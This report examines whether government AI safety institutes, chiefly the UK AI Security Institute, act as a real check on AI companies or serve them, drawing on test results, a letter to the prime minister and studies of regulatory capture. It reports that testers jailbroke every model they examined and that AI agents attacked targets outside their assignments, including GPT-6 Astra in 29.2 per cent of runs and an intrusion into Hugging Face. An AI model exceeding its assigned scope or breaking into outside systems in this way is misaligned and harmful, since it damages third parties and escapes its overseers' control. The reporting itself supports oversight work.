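Labour ministers have praised the companies but also viewed them with some suspicion. In a statement that UK Parliament published in February 2025, Peter Kyle said that American companies "have led the way in taking security risks seriously", but that Britain still had to scrutinise every model, whatever its country of origin. The government kept to this position when the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson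 replied that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

The institute's own leaders tend to base their case on the speed of AI development. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, told The New York Times that how fast the technology moved compared with governments kept her up at night. This is an argument for having experts in government before a crisis, since a ministry could not hire and train a hundred of them during one.

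American supporters put more emphasis on what the government needs to know. The White House wants a bigger budget for the US centre, and some members of Congress want to give it new work. Representative Pat Harrigan co-leads the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the centre track how far AI systems are helping to build their successors. Harrigan said he wanted to understand this "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill is a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, so part of the pressure for a stronger public tester comes from inside the companies.

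Support for AI oversight in general is wider still. After Mythos, the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to five senior officials to urge a more strategic approach to the security risks of advanced AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026)). Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wants a law requiring developers to work with government experts to test their models. Neither position implies support for the present centre.

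### What the tests have found

Most of the published record comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, was the institute's first public summary of its results and covered two years of testing. Institute staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. By May 2026 they had found major gaps in every leading model they examined, including Claude and Gemini, according to The Indian Express.

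A test that every model fails cannot tell a good model from a bad one, so the institute also measures how long its testers need. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of forbidden request. Computer Weekly gives this result along with the report's main measures of ability:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in the December 2025 report |
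|---|---|---|
| Time to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 10%, two years before | About 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | 5%, in 2023 | Over 40% |

The first row is favorable to the companies, and the other two are less so. Several hours is an obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a determined group. The time also depends on both the safeguards and the testers' skill, so if the testers improved over those two years, the figures understate how much the safeguards improved. In the spring of 2026 the institute's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on models, still needed only about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

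The institute has also raised its estimate of how fast AI models' cyber abilities are improving. In December 2025 it said that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and it found that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. At the first rate the length almost triples in a year, and at five months it grows more than fivefold. The difference matters to anyone planning a country's cyber defences, who should also expect the estimate to change again.

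The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement. That is quick for a government body, and it was possible only because the testers already had the model and a test to run on it. One of the institute's tests in this period was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

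In August 2026 the institute reported on 122 runs in which AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, which shows that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is. The institute's September findings on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, include a rate. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests were simulated, and customers get a version with the safeguards on, but a company would be unlikely to advertise that its newer model did this more than four times as often.

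Other results do not concern any particular company that benefits from the institute's goodwill. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This suggests that safeguards on closed models delay misuse only briefly, because anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its protections without the developer watching. The institute also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which lets other researchers examine its methods.

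The tests find faults, and the institute publishes some results that reflect badly on the companies. It is unknown how representative those results are, because the institute keeps much of its research private and the US centre had stopped publishing by November 2026.

The public may also have to wait longer for results than it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The findings on GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

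Parliament has also had some trouble getting a meeting with the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Such delays happen in any busy department over a summer, but they matter more for an institute whose claim to be a public check depends on elected politicians being able to question it.

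### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's bluntest public statement, a four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, began as private advice. It is dated Sunday 29 November 2026, the day after Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of their research. On the Monday, Burnham quoted the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister, and Downing Street published it that afternoon. Burnham had asked the institute to make it public, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

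The letter's central warning was that companies "are now using AI to build their next models", with evidence that this speeds up development (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). If this continued, one AI system might design a better one, which would design the next, with little human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter said that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also said that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

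That sentence is narrower than some of the headlines. It means that nobody has shown the techniques will work on much stronger models, not that they will fail. This is a reason for caution only if such models are coming soon, so De Zoete and Burnikell spent much of the letter on how soon those models might arrive.

Inc. Russia reports that Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the company's research, though Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. Inc. Russia also reports that the average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. By September, those agents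 would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at OpenAI's public prices.

The danger exists even if people remain involved. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than the staff can check, a company will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and an error they miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so outsiders could learn about a dangerous ability long after it appears. The letter warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

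De Zoete and Burnikell described themselves as "highly uncertain" and listed things that could slow progress: too little computing power, a shortage of new training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' internal estimates.

This last admission matters for the defenders' case because, although the letter draws on three years of the institute's own testing, its figures for automated research come from inside the companies. The institute could usefully pass those figures on to the prime minister and explain them, but it had not checked them itself.

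The warning was also not especially unwelcome to the companies, and it is a weak test of the institute's independence from Anthropic, whose staff had already made the same statement in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had written in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make a far more capable system behave as people intend. The letter itself cites companies among those who warn that AI may already be crossing safety thresholds, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

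The letter's comments on oversight are a better test, because companies have more reason to dislike them. The letter points out that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. But the remedy was a set of draft voluntary standards on monitoring, openness about automated research and risk management, which the institute promised within weeks. A parliamentary committee chair had already asked the government in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to a letter on the UK Parliament website.

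### Whether the findings changed a model or a release

There is fair evidence that companies repair safeguards after the institute breaks them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, a figure from the science department's annual report for 2025/26. Both accounts come from the institute's side, and the vulnerabilities it finds may not all get fixed. Jailbreaks now take hours rather than minutes, which is also consistent with companies repairing their safeguards. But companies run their own tests and hire private testers, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

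The findings also changed what the government did. On 15 April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that new models could do work which had previously required rare criminal expertise (*Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The government's announcement cited the institute's analysis of Mythos (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). Ministers could warn companies about a model those companies could not yet buy, and could rely on their own experts as well as Anthropic. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the claim that a state needs its own testers.

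Evidence that an institute's finding delayed a release is much harder to find. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos when the institute published its results. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The institute published findings on the same day as that news, but they concerned the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market. It is also unclear whether the institute's test led OpenAI to tighten the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

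Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is weak evidence of a public check, because Amodei presented it as voluntary. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and put more than 100 additional employees onto safety projects. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, which he described as a step to meet a higher standard.

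A private warning from an institute might still have influenced any of these decisions, because neither side has to disclose one. A company might also prefer to present a delay as its own idea. But the public evidence doesn't clearly show that any institute has stopped or postponed a frontier model, so defenders have to base their case on repairs and better-informed ministers.

The incidents of 2026 point to another limit. KTVU lists six between July and September, and names no government institute as the discoverer of any of them. In each, AI systems broke into outside organisations or tried to, or a company halted a model over safety. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. Anthropic found three breaches by reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs, and Google disclosed three more after enquiries from The Wall Street Journal. Transluce, a private research laboratory, reported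 attempts on a Canadian government website but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

Several of the breaches happened during the companies' own testing, where no government tester was present, so they are not a great failure of the institutes' tests. The UK institute usually gets access to a model shortly before its release, and its researchers do not get information about how companies train the leading models. In November Amodei, who heads one of the tested companies, proposed a stronger check than the British or American institute can provide. Under his proposals, evaluators would work inside the companies with the same sort of access as employees, testing would be compulsory, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

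## The case that the institutes serve the companies

Critics see the institutes' good relations with the companies, which defenders praise, as a warning sign. Public-interest groups accuse the institutes of studying the risks that companies prefer to discuss, and of giving governments an excuse not to legislate. Free-market writers rely on the same economic theory to make nearly the opposite complaint, that governments' concern with AI safety helps the largest companies shut out smaller ones.

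### How an agency comes to serve an industry

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...".

His explanation starts with how much each side has at stake. Suppose a rule brings five companies £100 million a year and costs 50 million consumers £2 each. Each company gains £20 million, which easily pays for lawyers and lobbyists to follow the rule through every draft. The public loses as much as the companies gain, but hardly anybody will give up an afternoon to object over £2. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, adds in an essay on AI that large firms have already borne the cost of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have nobody to speak for them.

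Sometimes an industry pays its regulator. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven workers, a federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. The Obama administration abolished the agency. The main critics of AI safety institutes do not allege anything of this kind.

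Capture can also happen when everyone behaves honestly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this can happen. One is information capture, in which companies shape what officials know. For example, a developer may publicise the good uses of its model and say nothing about its training data. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to fight over technical details because they know the figures far better than their challengers, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

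Cultural capture can occur when officials who attend the same events as engineers and admire their skill come to share the industry's assumptions. One interviewee said that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Career prospects can have a similar effect, because an official who may want a job at an AI company in two years has a reason not to antagonize it, even if the company never mentions a job. Another interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because nearly all credible experts either work in the industry or would want to join it after a spell in government.

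According to *Law Proofing the Future*, capture is more likely when innovation is fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. A food inspector can buy a product in a shop and send it to a laboratory, but a government tester cannot look inside a closed AI model unless its developer agrees.

### How to tell capture from cooperation

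An institute has to talk to companies to do its job, so contact alone doesn't prove that it serves them. Scholars disagree about what else a critic has to show.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó uses the loosest of the common definitions of capture, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, companies captured the UK institute as soon as they negotiated the terms of access, but industries have also captured almost every public body that consults anyone. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes a narrower definition from the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, under which an agency is captive if it consistently adopts the policies favoured by the companies it regulates.

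Wei and colleagues set the strictest of the three tests for capture. They require a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and an identifiable channel through which industry influence brought it about. This excludes bad policies that companies had no part in, which are failures of government, and good policies that companies lobbied for, which are ordinary politics.

This test is demanding, as the UK institute's decision to drop bias as a subject in February 2025 shows. A critic would have to show both that the change left the public worse off, which is arguable, and that companies caused it. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) instead describes the institute's new name as part of a British move towards the priorities of the Trump administration. If that is right, the institute changed because the British government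 wanted to please the American one. Companies may have welcomed the change, but that would not show that they caused it.

The first half of the test is difficult too, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some also named innovation, national competitiveness and legal certainty. An institute that helps a company release a model a month earlier might serve some of these goals and damage others.

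The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company's interest clearly diverges from the public's. Finding a flaw in a model's safeguards reveals little about an institute's loyalties, since the developer usually wants to know about the flaw too. Recommending a law that would cost the developer money would reveal more. The letter to Burnham is slight evidence that the UK institute serves the companies, because its directors offered a voluntary remedy. But British officials rarely call in public for laws that their ministers have not proposed, so the letter may show deference to the government rather than to the companies.

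### The public-interest critics

The public-interest case took shape at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Amba Kak, who heads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", according to AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*. She made a similar argument to government leaders and company executives on the summit's second day, warning that a handful of private firms could tighten their hold over the economy and social institutions (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). In a joint statement that the Ada Lovelace Institute published after the summit, civil society groups objected to treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on AI.

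Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* noted that the summit's schedule called the new systems "frontier AI", which echoes the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up to police themselves. The institutes adopted the term and, according to critics, the industry's view of risk too. That view focuses on the most advanced models and what their successors might do, and largely ignores harms from ordinary products, such as a biased hiring tool or a mistaken face match that leads to an arrest.

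Companies have a reason to prefer this picture. A rule meant to prevent a future catastrophe may cost them little this year, while a rule against biased hiring would apply to products they already sell. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies draw attention to text and image generation and away from military, police and surveillance uses. The researcher added that when someone raises those uses, the companies treat them as somebody else's responsibility.

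Two events in 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra, have weakened part of this argument, because the dangers of the most advanced models no longer look remote. An institute that shares a company's worry may also have got it elsewhere, since many academic researchers share it too.

The complaint about neglected harms has held up better. Opinio Juris says that the British and American bodies now focus only on security. That overstates the change in Britain, where some of the social research survived, although the work on bias did not. The best defence of the narrower focus is that a specialist body need not cover every harm if other regulators cover the rest. The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that Britain's sector regulators need more powers, more money and help from the government's institute to do that.

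A related criticism is that the institutes define expertise too narrowly. The Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that no field has ever made a technology safer by ignoring most of what people already knew about safety. An institute that hires mainly machine-learning engineers may miss problems that a hospital safety officer or a discrimination lawyer would notice. But a discrimination lawyer is not much help in judging whether a model can break into a power company's systems. The institutes need engineers for the work they do now, so the criticism is really about which work they chose to do.

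### Whether the tests suit the companies

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported on testing methods after talking to dozens of specialists in industry, research and civil society. Many of the evaluators among them said that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies naturally develop tests of performance and of failures that would embarrass them, so a public institute that borrows their methods also takes on some of their priorities.

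The Ada Lovelace Institute gave three further reasons why a test result may not tell the public much. First, a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which the model does well. Second, a developer can change the model after the test. Even a small change may remove a safeguard, so the version customers use may behave differently from the one the institute tested. Third, a product's safety depends on where and how people use it, which model tests leave out. For example, a model that gives harmless answers in a laboratory may still give bad advice in an app for people with eating disorders.

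*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes the first part of this case more strongly, arguing that regulators often treat benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) like crash tests for cars. A crash test works because engineers understand cars well enough to predict what will happen in a real accident from a staged one. Nobody can yet predict from a benchmark score how an AI model will behave when people use it, so a good score does not show that the model will be safe.

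These objections apply less to the institutes' later work. A simulated network attack is closer to real conditions than a questionnaire is, and a red team that breaks a safeguard has proved that somebody can break it. But an institute's warnings are more reliable than its reassurances, because a danger that testers find is real, while testers who find none may have missed it or tested the wrong version of the model.

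When the British institute changed its name, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned against superficial checks that would give AI systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and said that safety-critical evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* gives the usual reply, that the UK institute does not declare any system safe. This is true but only partly reassuring, because a company can still tell its customers that the government has tested its model, and few customers will look up what the test could not show.

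The critics do not want testing to stop. The Ada Lovelace Institute's later study concluded that evaluations were useful but needed other oversight alongside them, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

### Whether the institutes replace regulation

The most serious charge from this camp is that an institute without powers protects companies from a regulator that would have them. Governments face public demand for action on AI. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. Opening an institute is a visible response that costs little and upsets no company. When people later ask for a law, ministers can say they are waiting for the science, which is never finished because the models keep changing.

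The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the result "testing without teeth". It compares the system with one in which drug companies set the standards for their own medicines and the regulator cannot refuse approval. In reality, drug companies help to design clinical trials, but the regulator decides whether a medicine goes on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the UK institute and other regulators to have similar powers over AI, including to block a release or withdraw a product. It also wants them to have a legal right to see models, training data and documentation.

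The timing fits the charge. Three years after the Bletchley summit, Britain has an institute with a growing budget but no law on frontier models, although the government had accepted by May 2024 that it would eventually need to legislate.

But it is difficult to show that the institute caused the delay. Birhane and colleagues mention the delayed British AI bill as an example of a government weakening its own rules, and the news article they cite attributes the delay to a wish to align with Trump's policies. Most governments have neither an institute nor a law for frontier models, so ministers can avoid legislating without an institute. Binding rules can also coexist with bodies that study advanced AI, as they do in the European Union and China. But in both places the rules came first, so neither case shows whether an institute makes a later law less likely.

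The founders of the UK institute expected it to have the opposite effect. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that the institute would help to understand the risks of advanced AI and "enable its governance". Some of its work has probably increased the pressure for a law. The letter to Burnham, for example, made it harder for the government to defend not having one.

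The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the critics make. The institutes gave governments a respectable way to put off legislation that many of them were reluctant to pass. The delay benefited the companies, and the public may have lost three years to it. It would count as capture under Wei and colleagues' test only if companies had pushed for institutes in order to avoid laws, and nobody has published good evidence of that.

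The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a levy on AI companies to fund the regulator it proposes. It estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. The UK government's institute may have a budget close to that after the October 2026 increase, but if it became a regulator, the money would have to cover inspections, enforcement and court cases as well as tests. A levy would make the regulator depend on the industry for its income, but this is less dangerous than depending on donations, because a company cannot withhold a compulsory payment when it dislikes a decision.

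### The free-market critics

The R Street Institute thinks the danger lies in regulation itself. Its essay uses Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which is named after the supporters of American laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they made money when legal shops closed. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could quote the Baptists when they defended the laws in public.

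According to the R Street Institute, safety campaigners are the Baptists in AI and the largest developers are the bootleggers. The campaigners may be sincere. A rule requiring expensive tests costs a large company a small part of its revenue but may put a start-up out of business, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. Companies can also help write the legal definitions so that most of the burden falls on others.

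Competition gives AI companies a motive to influence regulation, since a company that cannot stay ahead by making better models might try to shape the rules instead. The R Street Institute reports that prices for generative AI models, adjusted for quality, fell by about 80 per cent after 2023. The technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. But if prices are falling this quickly and newcomers keep catching up, the leading firms may not have had much success in keeping competitors out.

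Some American officials make the accusation more bluntly. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. His main complaint was about state regulation, however, and the administration he worked for kept the US centre and later asked Congress to more than double its budget, so it evidently did not think a government testing body was necessarily part of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues advise some caution about such accusations, because companies and investors who oppose regulation also stand to gain from calling it capture.

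The argument has an obvious gap as a criticism of the institutes, because the British and American bodies cannot make anyone take a test and so do not impose a compliance burden on small firms. That burden would arise later, if large customers began to expect a government test or a law made the institutes' methods mandatory. A start-up might then wait months for a test slot while OpenAI and Google already had agreements. An institute could prevent much of this by testing small firms' models free of charge or by exempting models below a certain level of ability.

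Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it or repair its safeguards on their computers. Companies that keep their models closed could therefore comply far more easily with a law that made developers responsible for later misuse. The UK institute's finding that open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks could be used to argue for such a law, which would benefit the closed developers. The finding may still be correct, and other researchers can check it on the same models.

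In economic theory, safety rules do not always reduce quality or competition. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a company that builds a general-purpose model, and specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. A weak standard for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. A suitable standard for both can improve safety and performance together, because each firm can rely on the other to do its share. The analysis is mathematical and uses no data from real firms, but it suggests that the most worrying arrangement is a weak rule that applies to small downstream firms and exempts the big developers. Several experts told Wei and colleagues in interviews that AI companies were lobbying for rules on uses instead of on the models themselves.

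The R Street Institute would rather leave safety to private ordering, meaning rules that firms, insurers and professional bodies make and enforce among themselves. Several such bodies would compete, and one that approved unsafe models would lose its reputation and then its customers. The essay offers insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples. Rating agencies are an awkward example because they gave top ratings, which the sellers paid for, to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Private AI auditors could face the same temptation. One of Wei and colleagues' experts also noted that auditors and companies already meet at the same events.

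Competition between private rule-makers also works only if the people harmed by a bad decision are customers who can go elsewhere. A firm that buys an unreliable chatbot can change its supplier, but a hospital that loses its network because somebody else used a badly protected model cannot, because it was not the supplier's customer.

### Where the two camps agree

Kak warned at Bletchley that if industry sets the tone, "we're going to see regulation that further entrenches industry interests". The same warning would fit in the R Street Institute's essay. Both camps think that a few companies have too much influence over AI policy and that officials depend too heavily on them for information, and both suspect that talk of safety can serve as cover.

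Public-interest and free-market critics propose opposite remedies because they expect a captured state to make different mistakes. Public-interest critics expect it to do too little, so they want more powers, independent funding and more people involved in decisions. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, go furthest and argue for an openly anti-capitalist policy with democratic control over AI infrastructure. Free-market critics expect the state to do too much and to favour the wrong firms. They reason that if companies compete to control a regulator's powers, adding to those powers gives the companies more to gain.

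If the free-market critics are right, we would expect the leading companies to ask for compulsory tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. If the public-interest critics are right, we would expect the companies to prefer a well-funded institute without powers. Both have happened, as Amodei has asked for mandatory testing and techUK has asked for a bigger budget for the existing voluntary institute.

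Public requests are weak evidence of motives. Wei and colleagues heard several explanations for why companies support regulation. Some may care about public safety. Others may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI rules in public are much less supportive in private.

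The remedies are partly compatible. A public body could have the power to inspect the few largest developers but not start-ups, which would answer much of the complaint about raising rivals' costs. A requirement to publish methods and results would let both camps check whether the tests favour anybody. Neither arrangement would satisfy critics who object on principle to state power or to private ownership of AI.

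### What the academic studies measured

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came mostly from American research bodies, think tanks and advocacy groups, and included two current or former congressional staffers and a few Europeans. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

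Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Companies do this by influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider, for instance by presenting AI policy as a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of those experts doubted it. One said developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, which is no longer true. The other said legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

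Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none at all, which supports the public-interest critics' case. But most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their work that this had happened. Their sample was small and not random, showing people a list may have prompted some of the answers, and the study left out any benefits of industry influence.

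The study does not examine a safety institute, and the little it contains on the subject is mildly favourable to them. No expert suggested that companies were then seeking capture through the design of government institutions. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government to reduce its reliance on industry, and suggest fully funding NIST. On this view, an institute with its own experts helps to counter capture. But the interviews took place when the American institute was only a few months old, so the experts could not have judged how it would behave.

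Birhane and colleagues studied news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances in all. Their results depend a great deal on which set of articles one looks at:

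| Finding | 25 articles shared by researchers | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

The researchers chose the first set because it was about capture, so its higher figures are unsurprising. The Reuters column is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, and lobbying appears in only about two of its articles. Lobbying mostly happens in private, where journalists are less likely to report it, so the low count does not show that it is rare.

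The categories also leave much to judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. They had at least one in common for another 44 and none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but a different pair of readers might have reached a different final list.

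A more basic problem is that the study counts possible causes of capture without checking the outcome. Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive and cannot show how far capture has gone or what caused it. An article in which a minister repeats an industry argument counts as an instance even if the argument is correct. Under Wei and colleagues' test, this establishes at most one half of capture.

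The study names no safety institute, even though one of its search periods covers the summit at which Britain launched the first. This may be partly because the team kept only articles whose titles contained words such as "summit", "policy", "antitrust" or the names of large companies, and the list did not include "safety" or "institute". One of the 27 mechanisms, in which a government adopts the industry's framing and ignores others, closely matches the complaint about Bletchley, but the researchers did not apply it to the institutes' choice of tests.

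*AI safety and regulatory capture*, a paper by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf published in August 2025, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, according to the abstract on the Longterm Wiki. Metcalf means that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. He describes the resulting harms and criticises several proposed remedies. He warns about what could happen and does not claim to measure how often it does. His argument concerns binding rules on making and using AI, so it applies to the institutes only if their tests become part of such rules.

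An October 2024 report by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compares the institutes across jurisdictions, according to Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024). The law firm Burges Salmon summarises the criticisms the report collected. Some analysts thought that the first institutes were too specialised and duplicated the work of standards bodies, and others saw the institutes' relationship with industry as a risk to their impartiality. The report recorded this perceived risk when most of the institutes were less than a year old. Judging whether the perception is accurate requires evidence about access, donations, staff, subsidies and liability, which neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues collected for any institute.

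## Whether dependence on voluntary access weakens the tests

A company that gives an institute its models voluntarily can also stop. If the testers publish a damaging report or ask for another month of testing, the company can release its next model without giving them access, and an institute without models to test has little to tell its ministers. The testers therefore have a reason to please the companies whose models they test, even if no company ever makes a threat.

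Dependence on voluntary access could weaken the tests in two ways, because an institute might not get some models at all, or it might go easy on the ones it does get. Missing models are fairly easy to document, and the UK institute missed at least one in 2026. Leniency is much harder to detect, because a lenient report on a dangerous model can look the same from outside as an honest report on a safe one.

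### What the agreements cover

Most of what the public knows about the access agreements comes from announcements. SC Media reported that OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US institute in 2024, covering access to new models before and after release. Such memorandums record both sides' intentions and are usually not legally binding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both partnerships were continuing in May 2026 under updated memorandums.

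How much access testers get matters as much as when they get it. Burges Salmon describes the UK institute's access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent as "deep" and "non-public". It included "helpful-only" variants, which try to answer every request. British and American testers also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. This let them find a weakness, wait for the fix and attack again, whereas an outsider with an ordinary account would have seen only the finished filter.

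A company does not have to provide any of this. It could keep a promise of early access by giving testers the ordinary product a week before release, and they would learn far less than they do now. An institute can therefore lose useful access even if the company never refuses outright.

The American framework allows a maximum of 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, the clearest public figure for the time allowed. If the UK institute counts as one of those partners, it could get a model a month after the Americans do. By the end of June, the White House had said little about which models the review would cover, according to Khaleej Times' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). In September, organisations from the left and the right jointly asked the administration to release its unpublished AI security framework, according to Semafor's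 *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The announcements also leave open whether a company can veto or edit a report. The UK institute has said that it limits what it publishes to protect proprietary information, which probably gives developers some influence, since they know best what is proprietary. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic published their analyses of the same incident on the same day, 23 October 2026, so they evidently coordinate the timing at least some of the time. Coordination is normal in computer security, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, but it would also suit a company that wanted to manage the news.

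### How the UK institute lost access in 2026

The institute had struggled to get access to models before. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the promises at Bletchley, that most leading developers had not let it test their newest models before release. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Access improved a good deal after that. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

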